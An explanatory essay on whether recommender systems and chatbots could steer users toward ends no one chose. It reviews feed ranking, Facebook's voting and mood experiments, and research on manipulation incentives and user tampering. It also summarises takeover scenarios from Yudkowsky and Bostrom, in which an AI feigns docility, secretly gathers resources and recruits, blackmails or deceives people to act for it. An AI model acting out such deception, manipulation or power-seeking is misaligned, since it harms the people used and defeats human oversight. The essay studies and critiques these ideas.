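# Could AI systems on social platforms steer people toward ends of their own?

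## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Social platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X use artificial intelligence to decide what each user sees. Recommender systems make most of these decisions. They predict how a user will respond to items such as posts, videos or adverts, and use the predictions to choose or rank what to show. The ranked stream of items is the user's feed. In the 2020s several platform companies added chatbots, which run on language models. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. Both recommender systems and chatbots influence people, and people often want them to. A listener who follows a good music recommendation may develop new tastes and be glad of them.

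Some researchers also fear that a system that records what people do and selects what they see next could steer them toward ends that no person chose, or get them to act for it in pursuit of those ends. Steering means changing what people believe, want or do through what a system shows or tells them, whether or not anything intends the change. This definition is deliberately broad. It covers both a music recommendation and a program that follows a plan to influence someone, but evidence of one is not by itself evidence of the other.

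### How a feed works

The process starts with a record of the user's behaviour. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, lists some of its contents: how many seconds a user viewed each post, by topic, which posts the user shared in the past 180 days, and whose posts the user took screenshots of. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of more than half a million entries.

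Engineers then train a model on the records of many users. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains that this training usually relies on indirect signs such as viewing time, searches and purchases, because few people rate what they see. The model estimates how likely a given user is to click on, watch or share a given item, roughly by looking at how similar users responded to similar items. Engineers put very little psychology into it. Narayanan stresses that the algorithms mostly find patterns in behavioural data and are not especially good at predicting what one person will do, since users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The algorithms do better in aggregate, across millions of people.

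Next comes the ranking. No platform can score every item for every user, so a cheaper step first cuts the pool down. On the large Chinese video platform that *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes, this step reduces billions of videos to several million candidates, which the system then evaluates against a numerical profile of the user's tastes. The score itself is usually a weighted sum. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified example from the researchers Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, in which P stands for a predicted probability:

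Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

Here is an example with invented numbers, leaving out viewing time. If a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 2 per cent chance of commenting on it, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26. A sensational video with a 5 per cent chance of a like, 5 per cent of a comment and 2 per cent of a share scores 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.40, so it ranks higher. If another model gives the video a 2 per cent chance of being clickbait, its score falls by 0.20 to 0.20, below the photo's. Machine learning produces the probabilities, but people pick the weights. The code that X released in May 2026 has the same structure. A model adapted from xAI's language model Grok-1 estimates the probabilities of fifteen actions for each post,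 and the chance that the user will block, mute or report lowers the post's score.

Finally, the user responds to what the feed has shown, and engineers train the next version of the model on data that includes those responses. The system therefore learns from behaviour that its earlier selections helped to produce, and it gets no direct evidence of how the user would have responded to the items it left out.

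Most of the positive terms in these formulas measure engagement, which is recorded activity such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. A company may care more about revenue, or about whether its users are content, but engineers can't use either to judge whether a particular post was the right one to show a particular person at that moment. They can measure engagement for every post, which is why, according to Narayanan, nearly all social media platforms make it the main target. Engagement is also tied to income. The Chinese video platform's revenue, for example, depends on how much people use the app.

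### What a chatbot adds

A recommender can only choose among existing content, whereas a chatbot writes its own messages for one reader and can change its approach in the next sentence if the last one didn't work.

It may also remember earlier conversations. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on everything a user has discussed with it, as well as facts the user asked it to keep, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. A newer version automatically builds and updates a profile from those conversations, as Tom's Guide reported in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and can switch memory off. But according to OpenAI's help pages, the summary may leave out some of the details and sources ChatGPT can use. Those sources can include files and connected email.

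People also talk to a chatbot as they would to a person. Psychologists have found for decades that people are polite to computers, return their favours and feel distress at seeing a robot mistreated. But Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, review evidence that people feel less gratitude and less anger toward machines than toward other people, and cooperate less with machines. A chatbot's words may therefore not carry the same weight as a friend's. Still, unlike a feed, a chatbot can speak to its user to ask a question, give advice or make a request.

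### Why it matters that one company holds everything

Advertisers usually know little about the person they want to persuade and see little of the result. A platform company can record what has influenced each user before, train a model on that record, and control what the user sees next. It can then observe the response and try again at very low cost.

Chatbots add what people say to the record of what they click. In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (2025), Meta told users that from 16 December 2025 their exchanges with its AI features would help to select the posts, videos and adverts they saw in most regions. Someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and adverts for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics and some other sensitive subjects to show adverts. It also said that more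 than a billion people used Meta AI each month. Google did the reverse, letting users in the United States connect its Gemini chatbot to their Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search (Woodward, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, 2026).

The arrangement also limits what outsiders can find out. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that they have no access to the ranking models of large platforms, and that only the owners of the behavioural data can process it at scale. X is a partial exception, since it has published code and a small trained version of its model. Researchers who suspect harmful steering still usually need the company's cooperation, even though such a finding would embarrass it.

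### Five questions about one late night

A woman who means to go to bed at eleven but is still watching short videos at one in the morning might say the next day that the app wanted to keep her up. Her remark combines several claims: that the feed changed what she did, that its training rewarded that change, that it selected the videos for that effect, that the end was one nobody gave it, and that she did something in the world on its behalf. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and in the simplest version of the case only the first is true.

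It did change her behaviour if she would have gone to bed with a dull feed or no feed. This is a comparison with something that did not happen, so the best evidence is an experiment that gives similar people different feeds. The experimenters still have to choose what to compare with. People change even without a recommender, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that the absence of a recommender could mean posts in random or chronological order, a competitor's system or no platform at all.

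Whether training rewards the change is a question about incentives. A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so would raise the score it is trained on, whether or not it learns the behaviour. One can check for an incentive by drawing the training set-up as a causal diagram. If a path runs from the system's choices, through a change in the person, to the score, the system has an incentive to cause that change. Suppose engineers trained this feed only on the immediate response to each video, which makes it a short-horizon system. The score would count whether she watches the current video but not whether it keeps her awake for the next forty, so the system would have no incentive to keep her up, even though the company earns more when she stays. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, wrote that most practical recommenders of any importance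 worked in a local and short-sighted way. If the engineers instead trained the system on her total viewing over the evening, the path would exist and the system would have the incentive. The argument that recommenders gain by changing their users, which researchers developed between 2019 and 2022, depends on the period the score covers.

A system might never act on an incentive, and Carroll and colleagues list possible reasons, including too little data, training or capacity. A system that does act for the sake of an effect is goal-directed, meaning that it selects its actions because they bring about that effect and would act differently if they stopped doing so. The idea comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which illustrates it with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow, but it would not do anything different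 if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had changed. A system can be goal-directed in this sense without having a mind or feelings.

If the woman's phone had locked itself at eleven whatever she watched, no choice of videos could have kept her up late. A model that scores each video by her immediate response would still have ranked them the same way, so by this test her lost sleep did not affect which videos it selected.

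Kenton and colleagues use a thermostat to show a complication with this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before and so fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. The same holds for many trained models, which are fixed once training ends but would have turned out differently if trained in a different environment. Anyone who calls a feed goal-directed therefore has to say whether they mean the model alone or the model together with its regular retraining, and which outcome they have in mind. Retraining would adapt this feed to changes in how people respond to single videos, but not to anyone's bedtime. How to run such tests on real platforms, and what they would prove, was in dispute from 2020 to 2025.

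A system has an end of its own if it pursues an outcome that neither its developer, its operator nor its user chose. Nobody chose the woman's tiredness the next day, but it does not qualify because it was a side effect that the feed did not pursue. The feed did maximise viewing, but the company chose that goal. Companies can revise such choices. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, then switched to expected viewing time after misleading thumbnails became widespread. Evidence that a system has an end of its own would have to show that it persistently pursued an outcome and that nobody had asked for that outcome.

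Recruitment means getting a person to act outside the conversation or feed in a way that serves an end the system is pursuing, whether by persuasion, attachment, pressure or pay. The woman only watched videos, so she was not recruited. She would have been if a chatbot had talked her into spreading its messages on other sites, or if an AI agent had paid her to collect a parcel. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a payment account. Recruitment does not imply that the end is the system's own, since the agent may be acting for its user.

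Answering yes to any of these questions also does not settle whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that learns to put mathematics exercises in the order that teaches best. Its training rewards it for changing what pupils believe, and it would be useless if it did not act on that reward, but the end it serves is the one its designers and pupils had in mind.

### Why the last steps matter for catastrophic risk

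A feed that makes people lose sleep can do a great deal of harm without having any end of its own. The concern about catastrophe is instead about loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The document lists persuasion and the ability to earn or seize money and computing resources among the relevant capabilities.

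Software has no body or legal standing, and any money it uses normally sits in an account that a person or company opened. It cannot sign a lease, carry a hard drive out of a building or appear before a bank clerk. A person can do all of these things for a wage, out of conviction or affection, or under threat, and need not know what the work is for. A system that could recruit people would therefore be less limited. If an owner had chosen the system's end, courts and regulators could hold that owner responsible and order them to stop. But if nobody had chosen it, the people who run the system might not know there was anything to stop, and the people it recruited might be the first to see its effects.

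## 2008 to 2018: early warnings and Facebook's experiments on its users

In the decade up to 2018, two groups warned that machines might steer people, mostly with different machines in mind. Writers on superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, imagined a future system with ends of its own that would need people to act for it. Critics of social platforms worried about software already in use and the companies that owned it. These critics could cite experiments that Facebook had run on its own users, one of them with 61 million participants, whereas the superintelligence writers had arguments but no experiments.

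### How a machine without a body might act

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, described one way in which an AI with nothing but an internet connection could come to act on the physical world:

1. The AI learns to design DNA sequences that code for proteins with chosen functions.
2. It emails the sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the molecules and send them out by courier.
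3. It finds at least one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or deceive into mixing the contents of the vials.
4. The proteins assemble into a very simple molecular machine that responds to signals from outside, perhaps sound from a speaker.
5. That machine builds better ones, which build better ones still, until the AI can manufacture more or less anything at the molecular scale.

In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that a machine more intelligent than people might also be superhumanly persuasive, and far better than people at predicting and manipulating social situations. He thought readers would underrate this kind of ability because the word "intelligence" makes them think of chess and mathematics. The person in the third step of his scenario is a recruit who has no idea what the work is for. He guessed that the scenario might take about a week once the AI had solved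 the protein problem, and allowed that there could be quicker ways.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the scenario six years later in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that only the protein design and the molecular manufacturing require more than human ability. People persuade gullible strangers on the internet to follow simple instructions every day.

That seems right about the third step, but the scenario needs just one helper only because it assumes a technology that does nearly everything else. If the mixture in the beaker did not turn into a factory, the AI would need premises, equipment and many more people, any of whom might ask questions or go to the police. Yudkowsky later remarked, in a passage that *Contra EY* quotes, that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, but voiced that doubt less often after AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind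 program that predicts the shapes of proteins. However, the scenario depends on designing proteins that join up into a working machine, which is a different task from predicting a protein's shape.

Bostrom treated persuasion more systematically. He listed six "superpowers", strategically important tasks at which a system might greatly excel: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economically productive work. Social manipulation covers modelling people's psychology and persuading them. A system with this power could recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into connecting an isolated computer to the internet, or persuade governments and organisations to adopt a policy.

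Bostrom's takeover story has four phases. Researchers first build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. It then becomes better than they are at designing AI, and each improvement speeds up the next, in what is usually called an intelligence explosion. In the third phase, the system secretly gathers money and computing power while pretending to be docile. In the fourth, it no longer needs secrecy and acts openly. During the third phase, the system has a plan but no way to carry it out in the physical world. It could hack robots and automated laboratories, persuade people to act as its "legs and hands", or buy services and influence. Bostrom thought one pliable accomplice would probably be enough.

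Bostrom argues that a machine that is good at programming need not be good with people at first. If it can improve its own intelligence, it can go on to develop whatever skills it lacks, including empathy and political judgement. His argument therefore depends on an intelligence explosion, and anyone who doubts the explosion has little reason to accept his conclusion about persuasion. The chapter does not address why the system would want power, which Bostrom discusses separately, and it gives no evidence about how far even a brilliant speaker can persuade an unwilling listener. Researchers began to measure that for chatbots only in the 2020s.

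Social platforms hardly appear in this literature. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligence might gain power by biasing flows of information or hijacking political processes, and he lists automated information filtering among the developments that could help it. But he suspects that such methods would be needlessly slow for a machine that could build its own infrastructure.

### The voting message of 2010

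On 2 November 2010, the day of the United States congressional elections, nearly every American adult who opened Facebook saw a notice at the top of the feed. It encouraged them to vote, linked to a polling-place finder and had an "I Voted" button. It also showed how many users had clicked the button, with photographs of up to six friends who had. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared three randomly chosen groups. About 60 million users got the full notice, 611,044 got it without the friends' photographs, and 613,096 got no notice. Two of the researchers worked at Facebook.

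Because users could click the button telling friends they had voted without actually voting, the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public records of who voted. Users who saw the full notice were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than users who saw nothing, or about four more voters per thousand people. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The version without faces had no measurable effect, but the groups in that comparison were too small to rule out an effect of up to half a point.

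Bond and colleagues estimated that the notice directly brought about 60,000 extra people to the polls. This is less than 0.39 per cent of 60 million (234,000) because they counted only people whose names they could have matched to a voting record. Roughly 6.2 million matched users had seen the full notice, and 0.39 per cent of that is 24,000. The states that supplied records held about 40 per cent of the country's registered voters, so dividing by 0.4 gives 60,000. The estimate assumes the notice had no effect on people they could not have matched, so the true figure could well be higher.

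The same team estimated that a further 280,000 votes came from people whose close friends had seen the notice. A user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote for each close friend who got it, and the average user had about ten close friends, whom the researchers identified by how often the pair interacted on the site. Ordinary Facebook friends made no detectable difference to voting. James Fowler, one of the researchers, said in UC San Diego's *Poked to vote* that "the person attached to" the button gets out the vote, rather than the button itself. The estimate of indirect votes is the less certain part of the total. When the researchers shuffled the treatments at random in simulations, chance alone produced effects of up to 0.174 points in the same direction, not far below the observed 0.224.

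Together the two estimates come to 340,000 votes, about 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population. That is a small share, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. A change that nobody could detect by watching one user can therefore matter in a close election when a company applies it to a whole country. It would matter more if the company showed the notice only to people likely to support one side, which Facebook did not do in this experiment.

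The effect also held up fairly well when the researchers repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, matched 15 million users to voting records and found turnout of 74.08 per cent in the treatment group and 73.91 per cent in the control group, a difference of 0.17 points that chance could explain. After they adjusted for who had voted in 2010, the estimate became 0.24 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated that there were 270,000 extra voters in total, two thirds of them close friends of people who had received the message.

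This time the researchers also tested the banner at the top of the page separately from the stories in the feed that said a friend had voted. Each seemed to add about 0.1 points, but neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Only the banner's effect seemed to spread to close friends. Jones and colleagues suggested that the stories had to compete with everything else in the feed, and noted that the stories also lacked the button and the polling-place link.

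These experiments show that a platform can change what people do offline, but they reveal less about ranking algorithms. People at Facebook and in universities wrote the message, decided who would see it and wanted more people to vote. The software did not help choose that aim, and it did not learn from the results how to get more people to vote.

### The emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiments, which tested whether people express more of an emotion when their friends do. In one experiment the feed hid some friends' posts that contained positive words, and in another it hid some that contained negative words. Depending on the user, each such post had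 a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden each time they viewed the feed. Users could still find the posts on their friends' own pages. Each experiment had a control group whose feed left out a similar number of posts at random.

The researchers then counted words in what the users wrote themselves:

| What the feed showed less of | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
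| Positive posts | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Negative posts | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

People who saw fewer cheerful posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand. The largest of these effects had a Cohen's *d* of 0.02, meaning that the averages of the two groups differed by a fiftieth of a standard deviation. If word use followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the treated group would be less positive than one from the control group about 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. An effect this small shows up only in a very large sample.

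The experiment also changed how much people wrote, which mattered more for Facebook's business. People shown fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words overall, and those shown fewer negative posts wrote 0.3 per cent fewer. The paper describes the experiment as partly a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, and on this measure they were.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock argued that even their smallest effect would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on Facebook in early 2013. The multiplication is correct, but it is less persuasive here than it is for votes, because a few hundred votes can decide an election. Slightly gloomier status updates don't combine into a single result in that way, and a very large number of them might not leave anyone noticeably unhappier. Whether the total mattered depends on whether the effect was concentrated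 in a few vulnerable people, which can't be determined from an average.

It is also unclear that anyone's mood changed. The software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, so "I am not happy" could count as positive. People also adjust what they say to suit their company. Someone whose friends seem to be having a bad week may keep quiet about a promotion out of tact but feel just as pleased about it. The researchers anticipated part of this objection. They noted that the word counts correlate with people's own reports of well-being. They also noted that simple mimicry could not explain why hiding negative posts made people write more positive words, but this leaves tact as a possible explanation.

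*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (2014) used rain as a natural experiment. Rainy weather changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it was not raining. This is good evidence that emotional expression spreads between friends without anyone altering a feed, but the study has the same difficulty, because it too measured what people wrote.

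Most of the public objections were about consent. None of the users knew they were in an experiment, and the paper said that they had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the study for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal rules that bind most university researchers, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* reported that the voting experiment had also enrolled its subjects without their knowledge.

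Liesl Yearsley, who ran the chatbot company Cognea from 2007 to 2014, made larger claims about influence in MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*. She wrote that the company got every change in behaviour it wanted from users, and that it could double sales or extend a few seconds of conversation to an hour or more a day. She also wrote that users talked to the software for longer than to human staff doing the same job, and that some told it their passwords. Yearsley gave no control groups or data, so her claims deserve much less weight than the results of the Facebook experiments. However, they concern software that could reply to users, which Facebook's feed could not do.

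### Chollet's control loop

In March 2018, it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a data firm that had worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign, had improperly acquired information on 50 million Facebook users. François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google and the main author of the programming library Keras, thought the loss of privacy was the lesser problem, and he explained his greater concern in a Twitter thread (2018) and a longer essay, *What worries me about AI* (2018).

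Chollet argued that a social network can observe its users closely enough to estimate what they think and feel, and can choose what they read and whose reactions they see, for years on end. Anyone who can both observe something and act on it can run an optimisation loop, in which they check its state, adjust the input and repeat until it reaches the state they want. Reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which choices bring the most reward over time, is designed for this kind of problem. Chollet added that human psychology has weaknesses that do not get fixed, while the algorithms keep improving. He concluded that whoever runs such a loop could come to control a population's opinions.

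Suppose an operator wants fewer people to support a new tax. When a user posts in favour of it, the system shows the post mostly to people who will attack it, and when the user expresses doubts, it shows them to people who will approve. It also selects posts by friends who dislike the tax, so that opposition looks more common than it is, and promotes articles that have already changed the minds of similar people. It then tracks what the user likes and writes the following week and adjusts what it shows. The system could do all of this with genuine posts. Chollet listed all of these tactics, along with the much older advertising tactic of linking an opinion to a group the user identifies with.

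Chollet thought this was already possible in theory but had not happened because the AI was still poor. Until 2015, he wrote, ad targeting across the industry ran on logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and deep learning had only started to reach news feeds and advertising around 2016. He expected Facebook's heavy investment in AI research to remove that obstacle.

Chollet's argument correctly describes what a loop could do if each part worked well enough, but in 2018 nobody had shown that the parts did. Chollet claimed that a platform's data could reveal how people would vote while they still felt undecided. Narayanan later judged that recommendation algorithms are not especially good at predicting individuals. A loop also needs a score for the thing it is meant to change. Facebook optimized its ranking for engagement, so to run Chollet's loop on political opinions, someone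 would have had to measure those opinions and add them to the score.

Chollet also cited Facebook's experiments as evidence, saying they had managed to "control the moods and decisions of unwitting users". That overstates a change of one word in a thousand. But the experiments were a poor test of his theory, because each applied one fixed change for a day or a week and never adjusted it to how a user responded. His theory depends on many small adjustments adding up over years. They might equally fade or cancel out, and neither experiment could show which would happen. Researchers returned to the question in later feed experiments, and separately tested whether personal data makes a message more persuasive.

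Chollet's argument does not require an AI with ends of its own. People set the loop's target, and he feared companies seeking profit and governments or others seeking political power. He said the threat did not need a superintelligent machine, and he did not believe in the intelligence explosion on which Bostrom's scenario depends. In another essay, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he argued that no single human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself, though billions of people have had the chance. One could accept either his warning about Facebook or Bostrom's about superintelligence without accepting the other.

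As a remedy, he proposed that a feed show users what it is optimising for and let them change that goal, for instance to learning a subject. He also wanted the feed to show users how long they had spent on it and try to get them to leave once they reached their chosen daily limit.

### The replies of 2018

Much of the immediate response was about Chollet's employer, Google. The journalist Glenn Greenwald praised the thread but added that Google, too, exploited AI on a large scale with little transparency or public oversight. VentureBeat advised readers to consider the source. According to Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018), Chollet answered that the two companies were only superficially alike and that essentially nothing about the threat applied to Google.

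He argued in his essay that a product is dangerous if it meets most of four conditions: it observes users and controls what they see, it takes up hours of their day, it has a social side, and its owner profits from manipulating users and keeping them there. Search engines meet few of these conditions, since people can easily switch to a competitor if the results are bad. This is a reasonable defence of search but not of Google as a whole. Google's parent company also owns YouTube, which ranked videos by viewing time and met at least the first and last conditions fairly clearly.

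Simon DeDeo, who studies social behaviour at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nautilus that Facebook designed its product to make money by showing people things they want to see, in the hope that they would buy something. His view is consistent with Chollet's fourth condition, which is about such incentives, but it makes a careless pursuit of sales look more likely than a deliberate programme of political control.

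Fil Menczer, a computer scientist at Indiana University who studied false news, gave the reply that differed most from Chollet's picture. Ranking algorithms, including those of search engines, use popularity to predict what will engage someone. People tend to believe and share what fits their existing views, and their friends tend to hold similar views. So when a few members of a group believe a false story, the algorithm shows it to more of the group, who are likely to believe it too, and their clicks spread it further. On this account, a platform can shift what thousands of people believe without the company or the software aiming at any belief.

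## 2019 to 2022: the argument that a recommender gains by changing its users

In Menczer's account, changes in what people believe are a by-product of ranking by popularity. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a ranking system might also change people because doing so increases clicks. Software that maximises clicks can learn what each user likes to click on and show more of it. Russell thought it could do better by making users' clicks easier to predict, since it could then fill their feeds with items they would click on. He suggested that people with extreme political views may be easier to predict than moderates. If so, the system would get more clicks by making moderates more extreme.

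Chollet had imagined an operator who picks an opinion, measures whether users hold it and pushes them toward it. Russell's argument assumes only that the system optimizes for clicks. The feed could then move people toward the extremes even if nobody at the company cared what they believed, and managers could truthfully deny having any political aim.

A platform gains from users who reliably click on something, though, not from predictability alone, because a user who ignores every post is also perfectly predictable. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, gives two reasons why some tastes may bring in more clicks than others. The platform may have more content that satisfies them, or people who hold them strongly may engage more than people with mild interests.

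The worry is mainly about recommenders that use reinforcement learning. According to the summary in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023), such a system might learn to choose recommendations partly for their long-term influence on the user, not just for how well they fit the user's present interests.

### Two items and a longer horizon

An example with invented numbers shows why the period the score covers matters. A platform can show a user ordinary items, which the user clicks on with probability 0.5, or provocative ones, which the user clicks on with probability 0.4 the first time and 0.8 each time after that.

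| Period the score covers | Expected clicks, ordinary items | Expected clicks, provocative items |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Two steps | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |
| Endless steps, discounted by γ | 0.5 / (1 − γ) | 0.4 + 0.8γ / (1 − γ) |

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a click on the next step relative to a click now. Multiplying both entries in the last row by 1 − γ shows that provocative items win when 0.4 + 0.4γ > 0.5, or when γ > 0.25. Kasirzadeh and Evans set γ far above this threshold, at 0.999, in the simulation described below.

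A recommender with a longer horizon also loses future reward when it drives people away. Suppose some users quit the platform after their first provocative item. Over two steps, provocative items then earn 0.4 plus 0.8 times the share who stay, so they beat ordinary items only if fewer than a quarter of users quit. A long-horizon system is therefore rewarded for avoiding content that makes people leave, but not for avoiding content that they regret and keep watching.

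A sceptic could dispute nearly everything the example assumes. One exposure may not change anybody for long, or may put people off rather than draw them in. Even if the effect exists, a real feed contains thousands of items, each with a tiny influence, and a system might need far more data than it has to detect which ones lead to later gains.

### Incentives that a learner does not find

A system could gain from changing its users yet never learn to do it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when that happens. They begin with a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can become more accurate by learning more about its users, but also by changing their interests or driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. They call any change that an algorithm causes in its own future data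 "auto-induced distributional shift". Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. They judge performance over the whole run, so an incentive can be present even when the learner's training score omits it. In the click example, the incentive to show provocative items is present, but a one-step learner does not find it. The researchers were concerned that engineers might unknowingly rely on the incentive staying hidden, and then reveal it by changing the training method without changing the score.

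They built two very simple tests to check this. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers each round, both centred on zero, and its loss is the squared error. The first number, the steady target, always has a variance of 1. The second, the switchable target, normally has a variance of σ². But if the learner's last prediction for the steady target was above 0.5, the switchable target's variance drops to zero, so the target is exactly zero and easy to predict.

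The intended solution is to predict zero for both targets. Predicting just above 0.5 for the steady target raises its expected squared error from 1 to about 1.25, because the error now includes the square of the 0.5 offset, but it also removes σ² from the next round's loss. If σ² is 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an average loss of 2 per round, while one that keeps its prediction just above 0.5 has an average loss of about 1.25.

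An ordinary learner does not find this trade. It adjusts its predictions to reduce the loss in the current round, when its previous prediction has already fixed the switchable target's variance. Each adjustment therefore tends to pull the prediction back toward zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. A learner whose prediction has drifted above 0.5 now has an easier target and a lower loss, so population-based training tends to copy it. Learners trained without this copying almost never failed the test. Large populations trained with it often did, especially when copying was frequent, even though the loss function was the same.

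The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the learner should maximize only its score in the current round and defect every time. The basic learner passed, but learners trained with population-based training again often failed.

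Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, also cooperated, even without an outer process. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so cooperation tended to immediately follow cooperation, and the method credited the current move with points that the previous one had earned. Setting a system's horizon to one step therefore does not guarantee that it will behave like a short-horizon system.

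Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy they call context swapping. They ran several copies of the environment and moved the learners between copies after every step, so a learner that made a sacrifice left the benefit to whichever learner came next. On a platform, no version of the recommender would stay with the same users long enough to gain from changing them. In both tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although with ten learners and copying after every step, cooperation still occurred as much as 20 per cent of the time.

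In a simulated news recommender, an article in the top position always increased the user's interest in its topic, and groups of users came back more or less often depending on how much they liked what they saw. The recommender was a small neural network that predicted clicks. Over 20 trials, population-based training made it accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only once accuracy passed 60 per cent, and caused less below that level, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the effect.

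Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shifting tastes into the simulation. Their results show how a training method can make such shifts larger where they are possible, but do not measure how easily real readers' tastes change.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans, who had presented an early version of their work at a workshop in 2021, objected that these small networks and population-based training did not resemble the reinforcement learning that researchers were proposing for news and social media. They drew a causal diagram of the kind of recommender those researchers were proposing.

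Their diagram includes a hidden variable for each user's opinions and interests, because the system never observes these and they can differ between users with identical records. In their example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos, so Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Recommendations can change the hidden variable, which affects later clicks, so a path runs from a recommendation through the user's opinions and interests to the reward.

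Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a system manipulates a user's opinions to increase long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if the system would earn more reward by influencing those opinions. A system exploits tampering if it makes some recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers later disputed, among other points, whether a system that meets this second condition has a goal.

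Researchers had already proposed remedies for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the way its own reward is calculated. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these do not work for recommenders. A recommender's reward is calculated in a fixed way, by counting clicks or likes, and tampering changes how the user responds. Three of the remedies also require that a hidden variable, here the user's interests, not affect what the system observes next, but a recommender is useful because those interests show up in clicks. A fourth would reward the system according to a model of what the user originally liked. A user who became interested in politics independently would then get a feed that ignored the new interest.

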